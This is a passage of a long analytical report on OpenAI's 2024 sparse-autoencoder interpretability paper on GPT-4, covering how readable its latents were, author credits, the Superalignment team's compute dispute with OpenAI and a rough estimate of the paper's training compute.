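They measured the spread of the changes as (L₁/L₂)², where L₁ is the sum of their sizes and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If three scores out of ten change by 1 and the rest don't change, this gives (3/√3)² = 3, or 30% of the scores. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores. Removing a single number from the residual stream affected 60%, close to the figure of about 64% for random changes. The latents' effects are therefore much more specific than those of the raw activations, although a tenth of the scores is still a lot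 to interpret. The pattern reversed at k = 512, when the number of active latents approached the 768 numbers in the residual stream and the SAE was no longer really sparse.

The results on phrases and on switching latents off are the paper's most direct measurements of whether individual latents are simple and specific. Both come from GPT-2 small, a small, old language model, whereas the paper's most impressive SAE was trained on GPT-4's activations.

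### How readable the latents were

The researchers found latents in GPT-4 that responded to the same concept in several languages, and others that responded to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI's blog post featured one that was active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

Hand-picked examples prove little, but Gao and colleagues also included three latents chosen at random. One is easy to interpret because it activates on "Academy" and its equivalents in other languages. Another responds mostly to comments and other text in computer code. The third is baffling. Several of the passages that activate it most strongly come from patents about electrical layers and air ducts, but it also activates on passages about brain chemistry and a scale model with a turret.

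The passages that activate a latent most strongly may share an obvious theme, but weaker activations often don't fit it, so the theme can disappear in a random selection. The researchers thought most latents in their GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen passages that activated them. They were less confident about GPT-4, and wrote that a large fraction of the random activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. They hoped that better techniques, larger dictionaries and longer training would help.

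OpenAI also admitted that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. This gap is serious because people easily see themes in any set of passages. Korznikov and colleagues later found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, just below the 0.90 of fully trained ones.

The paper comes closest to a practical safety result in a small experiment on GPT-2. The researchers forced their profanity latent below zero, and the model then swore much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. This suggests that the latent influenced the model's behaviour. The experiment falls far short of detecting hidden aims in GPT-4, the kind of problem the Superalignment team had set out to solve.

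The researchers gave the language models only 64 tokens of text at a time, a few sentences at most, and thought this might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. An SAE also covers only one point in the language model, so it may show that a concept is active there, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it.

On LessWrong, one of the researchers added that SAEs might be inefficient at capturing some kinds of information and were not quite the right tool for tracing such chains of computation. The researcher guessed, with very low confidence, that working through these problems would take a year or two. OpenAI would have had to keep funding the research well after June 2024 to learn whether the method could do what the team wanted.

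## Who is credited, and for what

Four researchers did most of the work on the SAE paper, and all four still worked at OpenAI when it came out in June, though some left later. Of the nine authors, only Sutskever and Leike had already left. They were the best known, but their colleagues credited them with leading the team, not with any particular part of the research.

### The byline and the appendix

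Gao and colleagues list all nine authors under one affiliation, OpenAI. A symbol marks Leo Gao as the "Primary Contributor", and another marks Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu as core research contributors. The other five have no mark. An appendix describes what each person did:

| Author | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Primary | Wrote the training code and the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments; ran most of the experiments on scaling and SAE design; designed the test on known concepts |
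| Tom Dupré la Tour | Core | Studied shrinkage; trained the gated SAEs and another rival design for comparison; helped refine the formula for the error |
| Henk Tillman | Core | Worked on the short-phrase explanations, on recording activations and on finding interesting latents |
| Jeffrey Wu | Core | Studied the effects of switching latents off; wrote the code for the online viewer; managed the core researchers |
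| Gabriel Goh | None | Suggested TopK |
| Rajan Troll | None | Advised on optimisation, scaling and engineering |
| Alec Radford | None | Suggested the floor in the error formula; advised on scaling and on the test of known concepts |
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | None | "managed and led the Superalignment team" |

Gao wrote the fast routines that made large SAEs practical to train and ran most of the experiments that used them. The project may have relied so heavily on one researcher because it was short of people, or because Gao knew the code best.

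The marks reflect labour more than ideas. Goh has none, although he suggested the paper's central design choice. Radford was the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, and he and Wu were co-authors on a 2020 study of how language models improve with size. The interpretability researchers could therefore draw on some of OpenAI's most experienced people. This support was useful, but it required little from OpenAI, because advising takes far less time than running experiments.

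The byline also omits some people who contributed to the research. According to the appendix, Cathy Yeh worked with Wu on finding latents relevant to safety, but she appears only in the acknowledgments. Carroll Wainwright, who supplied an idea and code for one analysis, is not an author either. Yet the researchers listed two leaders as authors without naming anything those leaders had done on the project.

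The four marked authors would have made up about a sixth of the 25 or so people on the Superalignment team at the end. By comparison, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on a far smaller language model, has 25 authors. Anthropic may have put more people on the problem, but research groups differ so much in how readily they list people as authors that the number of authors is a poor measure of staffing.

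### The name of the team

Gao and colleagues write in a first-page footnote that "the Superalignment Interpretability team" conducted the project, although OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team. Other former members also kept using the name that summer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) credited the "superalignment scalable oversight team", which worked on helping people judge AI output too difficult for them to judge alone. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong language model to write solutions to maths problems that a weaker model could check, and credited the "Superalignment Games team".

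OpenAI had once advertised the team in its announcements. Its 2023 blog post *Weak-to-strong generalization* presented "the team's first paper", *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a weak language model could supervise a much stronger one. After the dissolution, OpenAI stopped mentioning the team in the blog posts that accompanied its papers, including the SAE post, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

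The researchers kept crediting the team in footnotes, and OpenAI allowed them to, but the company no longer mentioned the team in the posts most people would read. The footnote in the SAE paper is better evidence of the researchers' loyalty to their old team than of recognition from OpenAI.

The three papers record the departures differently. McAleese and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues marked Leike's name with the note "Work done while at OpenAI". Gao and colleagues did not mark Leike's or Sutskever's name, and mentioned "their departure" only in the acknowledgments. The 2025 conference version has no acknowledgments, so it does not show that the two leaders had left or that the team no longer existed. Researchers usually leave acknowledgments out of conference submissions to hide their identities from reviewers, and Gao and colleagues may simply never have put them back.

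### Why the blog post has fewer authors

OpenAI named only four authors on its blog post about the SAEs: Wu, Gao, Dupré la Tour and Tillman. The acknowledgments list Leike, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president and, like Sutskever, a co-founder.

OpenAI seems to have divided the names in its post by how much work people had done, not by whether they had stayed. The post's four authors are exactly the four whom the researchers had marked as primary or core contributors, and OpenAI moved Goh, Troll and Radford to the acknowledgments along with the two who had left.

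Brockman's name is weak evidence of support for safety research. The paper does not mention him, and OpenAI also thanked or credited him in three of the four other posts compared below.

| Research | Leike in the paper | Leike in the post | Sutskever in the paper | Sutskever in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining neurons, May 2023 | Author | Author, listed first | Author | "Suggestions" |
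| Weak-to-strong generalization, December 2023 | Author | Author, listed second | Author | "Contributors" |
| SAEs, 6 June 2024 | Author | Acknowledgments | Author | Acknowledgments |
| Critic models, 27 June 2024 | Author, listed last | Not named | Not an author | Not named |
| Prover-verifier games, July 2024 | Author | "Contributors" | Not an author | Not named |

OpenAI gave Leike less credit in its posts after he left. It had named him as an author of both earlier posts, even though Burns and colleagues did not list him among the primary authors of their paper. In the post on critic models, OpenAI mentioned all six of the paper's authors except Leike. Sutskever's credit hardly changed, because OpenAI had never named him as an author of these posts, even while he worked there.

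Leike's omission may not mean much, because OpenAI's credits on blog posts were loose well before anyone resigned. In the list of contributions for the paper on neurons, the researchers wrote that Nick Cammarata "effectively started the project" with his initial idea. In the accompanying post, OpenAI credited him only under "Figures" and did not mention Goh, who was also an author of the paper. Three weeks after leaving Leike out, the company named Leike again in the post on prover-verifier games.

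### Whether leading a team is enough for authorship

Machine learning has no single rule for authorship, but by custom the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last few places often go to its supervisors. The SAE paper follows this pattern, with Gao first and Sutskever, Leike and Wu at the end. Burns and colleagues had also listed the two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, just before Wu, without marking them as primary authors, when both still worked at OpenAI. The SAE paper therefore credited them after their departure much as the team had before.

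Medical journals are stricter. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the guidance of an international committee of medical journal editors, sets four conditions, and an author should meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important content
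- approving the final version
- agreeing to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work

Under ICMJE's authorship rules for medical journals, "general supervision of a research group" does not by itself qualify someone as an author. The appendix credits Leike and Sutskever with almost exactly that, so neither would qualify based on the appendix alone.

There is stronger evidence that Leike contributed to the research than that Sutskever did. In the acknowledgments, Gao and colleagues thank Leike and six others, but not Sutskever, for "many discussions about autoencoders and their applications", which could have shaped the design. Either man may also have made comments on drafts that the researchers did not record.

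Few machine learning researchers would find the byline strange. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes that the work behind a paper differs between disciplines, that the ICMJE conditions are "not always practical", and that papers often include "honorary" authors who do not meet them. The ICMJE's medical rules are still useful because they separate doing research from managing the people who do it. Listing OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of its alignment work on the SAE paper does not show that either spent much time on SAEs.

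The researchers had described the leaders' part in more detail in 2023. In their paper on neurons, they wrote that Leike and Wu had managed team members who worked on the project, and that ideas from Leike, Sutskever and two others had influenced its direction. The vaguer wording in 2024 suggests that the leaders were less involved in the later project, perhaps because they now had a larger team to run. The people writing the credits had partly changed, since seven authors worked on only one of the two papers, but Gao, Tillman, Goh and Wu worked on both and would have known how to credit a leader's ideas.

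### Sutskever's role after November 2023

Sutskever's credit is harder to explain than Leike's. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever stopped directing the team after Thanksgiving 2023 (23 November) and had no access to its work. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* describes an absence from the company's offices so noticeable that people joked about it online. This supports the claim that he stopped coming in, but not the claim that he stopped leading, because he could have directed research from home, as other reports said he did.

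The credit in the appendix fits either account, because Gao and colleagues write that Sutskever led the team but give no dates. He certainly led it from July to November 2023, so the statement would be true even if he had no role in the team afterwards.

Much of the work on the SAE paper probably came after Thanksgiving 2023. Its baseline is a design that Anthropic published that October. Gao and Wu were also primary authors of the weak-to-strong paper, which came out on 14 December, and they must have spent part of the autumn on it. The group may have started on SAEs before Anthropic's paper appeared, and Sutskever could have influenced the choice of method then. But if Kahn's sources are right, he was gone for most of the experiments.

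The credits on the Superalignment team's other work from 2024 support Kahn's sources. Leading the team evidently did not make Sutskever an author of everything it produced. The papers on critic models and prover-verifier games do not list him as an author. Neither does *Transformer Debugger*, the tool the interpretability researchers released in March 2024, although Gao and colleagues name Leike as one of its authors in their bibliography.

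Sutskever's authorship of the SAE paper may therefore reflect an early contribution that the appendix does not describe, or it may have been a courtesy. In the acknowledgments, the researchers say they are "deeply grateful" to both leaders for creating the research environment that made the work possible, which is warmer than the usual thanks to a manager. Sutskever could have helped create that environment in the summer of 2023 and then left it.

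### Credit for people who had left

Companies and universities routinely credit former colleagues, because authorship recognises work already done. OpenAI did so for its commercial models too. Its credits for o1, a model trained to reason through problems and released later in 2024, list Sutskever as one of 21 "Foundational Contributors". Keeping him and Leike on the SAE paper was normal research practice, and people would have noticed if OpenAI had removed them, especially so soon after they resigned. Crediting them required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI, so it is little evidence of how much the company valued their research.

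Authorship also does not show that either man approved of how OpenAI treated the team. Under the ICMJE rules, authors approve the final text and answer for its accuracy. Even if Leike and Sutskever followed those rules, they endorsed findings about SAEs, not their former employer's decisions about staff or chips. Leike praised the paper in public without withdrawing his criticism of the company. According to TIME, Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders when he left and said he believed they would safely build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. But he said this in a farewell message, and his authorship of the paper is not further evidence that he approved of the company's conduct.

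The paper's four main contributors kept their jobs, and David Farhi supported them after the two leaders left. OpenAI later listed Farhi under "Supporting Leadership" in the credits for o1, so he was probably senior enough to protect the researchers' time or to argue for the paper's release.

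## What Leike, other insiders and OpenAI said about computing and priority

Leike said that the Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and several anonymous colleagues described a worse shortage. In 2026, *The New Yorker* published the most specific figure, from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, although the company had promised 20%. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike within a day, defending OpenAI's general approach to safety without mentioning compute.

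### What Leike wrote

Much of Leike's thread of 17 May 2024 is friendly. He thanked his colleagues, listed his team's achievements, and said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI systems smarter than people.

Leike's broadest complaint was that over the years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, confidentiality and effects on society as well as alignment, so he was asking for more than extra resources for his own team.

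Leike's complaint about compute is narrower. He wrote that over "the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and that its research was getting "harder and harder" to do.

Leike did not mention the 20% pledge, give a figure or name any executive. He also did not say that OpenAI had suppressed his team's research, or that compute was always short. Some readers thought he had said more. In *OpenAI*, a long post that reproduces the thread, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised Leike as saying that the team was "starved for resources" and the company's public commitments on compute "dishonored". Other reports that week supported this conclusion, but Leike had not drawn it himself.

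Leike publicly praised the SAE paper on 6 June, which is consistent with his complaint because a team that is sometimes short of computing power can still produce good research. He had also praised his team's earlier work in the same thread that criticized the company. The paper fits his complaint in one respect, since the researchers said unspecified "compute constraints" cut short their largest training run.

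### Requests for extra chips

Four days after the thread, Kahn reported in *Fortune* on how the team got its compute, citing about six people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI gave the team a share far below 20% of the regular compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, according to these sources. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

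Such refusals would be a particular problem for work like the SAE project, because a team with a small regular budget may need extra chips for a single very large training run. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish some research.

A member of the team gave the news site TechCrunch a similar account, which thezvi quotes. The person said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, which stopped the team from doing its work. This person may also have spoken to Kahn, so may not be an additional source.

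Five of Kahn's sources backed Leike's account and said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal, and with him gone, the sources said, the team had nobody with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had had these problems from the start.

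If the five sources are right, the shortage may have been partly a consequence of that power struggle, but if the sixth is right, OpenAI was already failing to supply the team while it was still advertising the pledge. All the sources agreed that the team had never received close to 20%, and both accounts imply that it had to bargain for its chips. Sutskever's influence would have mattered much less if OpenAI had set aside 20% for the team.

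Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. The company was rationing its chips, and product teams may have been refused just as often. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI singled out safety research, but much better evidence that it did not give the team the protected share it had announced.

### An estimate of the team's share

The 1–2% figure comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, which *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher from the team told the reporters that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

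The estimate is hard to compare with the pledge because the two seem to use different totals. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the four people seem to have meant a share of everything the company had while the team existed. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. The total would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to match what OpenAI had promised. If the four people were counting chips rather than computing power, the team's real share was even smaller, because its chips were older.

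A small share of OpenAI's compute could still support a lot of research. Farrow and Marantz write that the promised 20% was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. At that value, each percentage point would be worth more than $50 million, so the team could have received a tenth of the compute it expected and still trained a very large SAE.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20% or spread it over four years, so a small share in the first year could have meant that most of the chips were still to come. Murati's reported answer makes that unlikely, and may therefore be more revealing than the estimate. Leike is the most likely source for the conversation,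 since he spoke to the reporters on the record. He was also more cynical about the pledge by then, and called it "a pretty effective retention tool".

Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Altman and treats the broken promise as proven. But even he thought the article, though mostly fair, was written to make things "look suspicious".

### OpenAI's answer

Altman first replied to Leike on 17 May, thanking him for his work and agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day Brockman posted a longer statement signed by himself and Altman, which a web forum reproduced under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

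Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had called early for international governance of AGI, worked to make GPT-4 safe to release, and kept improving the model's behaviour and the monitoring of abuse afterwards. They also cited the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted in 2023 to make its safety work on new models more systematic. They expected future systems to take actions on behalf of users, and wrote that making this safe would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". Their examples included scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's subjects. They promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", and said they would accept later release dates if a model had not yet reached their safety bar.

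Kahn thought the statement put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. "Theoretical" is misleading, because the Superalignment team's published research was largely experimental. The disagreement was over how much to spend on preparing for systems that did not exist yet.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for concentrating on current models. Nobody could run experiments on a superintelligent system in 2024, whereas testing and everyday use reveal faults in existing models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI had decided the best way to achieve safety was to put the technology in many people's hands and expose its flaws quickly. But this approach relies on people noticing the flaws, and OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it expected that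 people would eventually be unable to judge what their AI systems were doing.

The SAE paper fits both approaches. The researchers studied GPT-4, an existing model, with a method they hoped would also help with later ones. OpenAI could therefore have welcomed the paper while losing interest in the team's longer-term work.

OpenAI also argued that safety work belongs inside all its research teams. Axios reported that Google and Meta had spread their safety and responsibility staff across their companies too, and had likewise argued that this was better than keeping them in a separate group. Researchers who sit with the people training the newest models may hear about problems earlier and find it easier to get their methods adopted. Leike's team, for example, had developed InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback, and OpenAI went on to make that technique standard.

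Holmes took the argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Critics of such reorganisations told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team fits their argument poorly, because it was a dedicated team with a public promise of compute and its requests still failed. But spreading its members around the company would not fix that problem, and would make it harder for outsiders to tell how much compute their research received.

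Neither Altman nor Brockman disputed what Leike had written about compute, for example by saying that every team was short of chips or that his team had received more than he implied. Companies rarely discuss how they divide their computing capacity, so their silence is not an admission. But their statement, though detailed on other subjects, gives no reason to doubt his complaint.

By 2026 Altman was more open about how his views differed from those of researchers like Leike. In a *New Yorker* interview reported by Tech Brew, he said he disagreed with much traditional thinking on AI safety. He added only that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". This supports Leike's claim that he and the company's leaders disagreed about priorities, although Altman's views may have changed in the two years after Leike left.

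### Testimony in the Musk trial

Former OpenAI employees and directors testified about the company's commitment to safety in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The lawyers therefore had little reason to examine one research team's compute budget.

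Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, a separate group that studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she worked there. When OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, she could have looked for another job in the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work.

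Under cross-examination by OpenAI's side, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products require a great deal of computing power, such as OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but she said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman later argued in his own testimony that becoming a for-profit business was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. On this view, the products that Leike complained about help to pay for safety research. They may help to pay for OpenAI's computing power as a whole, but that does not explain how the company chose to divide it.

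Campbell's testimony supports Leike's complaint about priorities more than his complaint about compute. She was not on the Superalignment team, and the report of her testimony gives no figure for the team's share of compute. According to the report, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team. OpenAI had already confirmed in May that it had dissolved the team, so either Campbell or the reporter probably confused that reorganisation with a later one.

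Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that several other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. In a video deposition, the former board member Natasha McCauley said that the board had had "real doubts" about whether it could believe what Altman told it. Her testimony is evidence against taking Altman's assurances on trust, but she resigned in November 2023, before most of the events Leike described.

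The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict concerned Musk's legal claims, so it does not settle whether OpenAI gave the Superalignment team enough compute.

### How reliable the accounts are

Leike's original complaint, the only one of these accounts with a name attached, is also the mildest:

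| Account | When the shortage began or worsened | How bad it was |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's thread, May 2024 | "Past few months" | "Sometimes" struggling |
| TechCrunch's source, May 2024 | No date given | Requests "often" denied |
| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | Five said it worsened after November 2023; one said it began at the start | Flex requests "routinely" rejected; share never near 20% |
| *The New Yorker*'s four sources, 2026 | No date given | Share of 1–2% |

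The anonymous sources may have exaggerated, or Leike may have held back. People who left OpenAI at that time risked losing a lot of money if they criticised it.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed OpenAI's exit agreements on the same day as Leike's thread, and thezvi explains how they worked. Many employees earned more in units of OpenAI's future profits than in salary. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even the units they had already earned. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, but the document OpenAI gave departing employees also banned them from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public information, and from revealing that the ban existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events where they could sell their units.

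On 18 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, which people had already earned, and never would. He said that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it, that he had not known about it, and that staff had already spent about a month correcting the exit papers. The LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* objected that the important question was whether OpenAI had threatened to take the equity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Faced with that threat, he gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign the exit papers.

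These agreements make silence or praise from former employees much less informative. When Saunders was asked why he had left the Superalignment team, he answered "no comment", which could mean almost anything. Sutskever's warm farewell message is also weak evidence that he was satisfied with the company. Leike did not say in his thread whether he had signed an agreement, so its restrained tone may reflect legal caution, good manners or simply his opinion.

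The agreements also explain why Kahn's sources would not give their names. They told him they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Their anonymity still makes their evidence harder to judge, because readers cannot tell who had seen the compute budget and who had only heard colleagues complain about it. Some of them may also have spoken to *The New Yorker*, in which case its later article partly repeats Kahn's.

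Leike knew directly what the team had requested, but he later joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers and customers and benefits if people distrust its rival. That is a reason to treat his remarks to *The New Yorker* with some caution. It is a weaker reason to doubt the thread, because he posted it when criticism could still have cost him money and claimed less in it than his colleagues did. Some of Kahn's sources evidently still worked at OpenAI, since they feared for their jobs, and they had no obvious reason to help a competitor.

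OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the team's quarterly budgets and a record of its flex requests. None of the insiders produced these documents either, so the figure of 1–2% may be a rough estimate from memory. People could easily confuse 1% with 3%, but they are much less likely to remember 20% as 2%.

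## How much computing the paper needed, set against the pledge

Training OpenAI's largest SAE probably took about 0.2% as much compute as training GPT-4. The Superalignment team could have trained it with 1% of the company's compute, so the paper does not contradict Leike's complaint about a shortage. The 0.2% figure is rough. It leaves out trial runs and relies on outside estimates of GPT-4's size and training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

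### The run that stopped early

Gao and colleagues write in a caption that "compute constraints" cut the main run short. In an appendix, they write that limited compute also kept them from including the 16-million-latent SAE in their series of fully trained SAEs. The 2025 conference version has the same appendix sentence.

The researchers do not report how much more training their largest SAE needed, but their smaller experiments allow a guess. SAEs with 65,536 latents apparently needed 2–8 billion tokens to finish training, depending on the settings. If the tokens needed kept growing with the number of latents at the rates the researchers measured, the largest SAE would have needed roughly 55–290 billion. It was trained on 40 billion, between about a seventh and three-quarters of that amount.

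The caption is only weak support for Leike, because almost every large AI project runs into a limit on compute, and a team with its full 20% might have written the same thing. More training nearly always helps a little. The curve the researchers fitted to their GPT-4 results implies that ten times the compute removes about 18% of the error that extra compute can remove, so there is no obvious point at which a team has enough. They also chose to train a larger SAE when they could have fully trained a smaller one on the same chips, and they wrote that in practice they would ideally stop somewhat short of full training anyway.

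### The cost of training the SAE

Most of the work in training a large SAE is scoring the latents. For every token, the encoder compares the activations with the pattern of every latent, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activations. The total is therefore:

operations ≈ 2 × latents × width × tokens

The width is how many numbers GPT-4's residual stream contains. OpenAI has not published it, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* summarises an unconfirmed leak that allows an estimate. According to the leak, GPT-4 has 120 layers and 16 "experts", which are alternative blocks that it uses two at a time. Each expert has about 111 billion adjustable numbers, or about 925 million per layer. In the usual design, the count for one expert in one layer is eight times the square of the width, so the width would be about 10,750.

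With 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, scoring takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations. The fast routines in the paper's systems appendix avoid most, but not all, of the remaining work. The researchers found that scoring was "much of the compute" in practice. If that means at least half, all SAE training took between 1.4 × 10²² and 2.8 × 10²² operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that GPT-4's main training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and labels the estimate low-precision. By that figure, training the SAE took 0.07–0.13% as much computing as training GPT-4.

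At the assumed width, the SAE has about 340 billion parameters, roughly twice GPT-3's 175 billion (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). Training it still took little compute because the researchers used few tokens and could skip most of the calculations for inactive latents.

### The cost of running GPT-4

The researchers also had to run GPT-4 on the 40 billion tokens to produce the activations. According to the leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, so the researchers ran it on 0.31% of that number. Running a language model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, because training also requires working out how to adjust the model. The researchers needed only the first five-sixths of GPT-4's layers, so producing the activations took about 0.09% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

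| Part of the main run | Operations | Share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the latents | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.07% |
| Other SAE training | up to 1.4 × 10²² | up to 0.07% |
| Running GPT-4 for the activations | 1.8 × 10²² | 0.09% |
| Total | 3.2–4.6 × 10²² | 0.15–0.22% |

Producing the activations may therefore have taken about as much computing as training the SAE on them. The total would still be only 0.1–0.5% for any GPT-4 width between 8,000 and 16,000, even if Epoch AI's estimate were wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But that estimate and the leaked figures may come from the same source, so their rough agreement does not show that either is right.

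### Checking the estimate against the paper

Gao and colleagues draw one of their scaling charts in fractions of GPT-4's training compute. The labels on the axis run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, or 0.001%. The estimated compute for the main SAE training run is about 65 to 130 times the highest label. Both figures can be right because the chart shows the best error for each amount of compute, and the researchers could measure that trend with short runs that used little compute. Even if GPT-4's activations were no wider than those of GPT-2 small, at 768 numbers, the main run would still lie beyond the last label.

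The appendix on systems allows another check. The researchers split the largest SAE into 512 parts, which normally means using at least 512 chips at once. If each chip managed 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the maximum for Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip at the time, 512 chips would take three to six days to train the SAE. That works out to one to two seconds for each of the run's roughly 305,000 steps, which is plausible.

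### What the estimate leaves out

The project used more computing than its main run alone, because the researchers first tested their method on many smaller SAEs. Most tests on GPT-2 small would have needed very little computing. The paper lists settings for three rival SAE designs that amount to 91 training runs if the researchers tried every combination. With 32,768 latents each, the 91 runs together would have used about 3% as much computing as the main run.

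Running GPT-4 takes the same amount of computing however small the SAE is, so with only 32,768 latents, producing the activations for a token takes about a hundred times as much computing as training the SAE on it. The researchers could avoid most of this computing by saving the activations and reusing them. They probably did, since they trained the rival designs with six or eight passes over the same 6.4 billion tokens and used "similar settings" for GPT-4.

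Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the project's total computing from the paper. If the whole project used ten times as much computing as the main run, which is a guess, the total was about 2% of what GPT-4's training used.

### Three readings of the pledge

One of Kahn's sources listed three possible meanings of the pledge: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These readings differ because "compute" in OpenAI's announcement could mean chips, in which case the team would have a fifth of them for four years, or a total amount of computing, in which case OpenAI could divide the 20% over the four years, evenly or not.

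Comparing these readings with the computing the paper needed requires an estimate of how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A cautious assumption is that it had only the chips that trained GPT-4. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that training took 90 to 100 days, so the same chips could train nearly four such models in a year. At the speed assumed above, there were about 25,000 chips. OpenAI almost certainly had more by then, because it was also running ChatGPT for the public, and more chips would make every share in the table larger.

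| Reading | Chips in the first year | Computing in the first year, as a share of GPT-4's training | Part of it used by the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 5,000 | 77% | 0.3% |
| 5% a year | 1,250 | 19% | 1% |
| 1–2% a year, then the bulk | 250–500 | 4–8% | 3–5% |

The team would have had enough computing for the main run under any of these readings. If the whole project needed ten times as much as that run, it would have used about 3% of the team's first-year computing at 20% a year and about 10% at 5%. At 1–2%, it would have used between a quarter and a half, leaving much less for the team's other research.

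The three readings also differ on what would count as breaking the pledge, which left the team with very little to hold OpenAI to. If the company owed 20% every year, the far smaller share that Kahn's sources described breaks the pledge. If it owed 5% a year, it broke the pledge only if the team got less than that. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, nobody could have shown in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

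### What a small share could pay for

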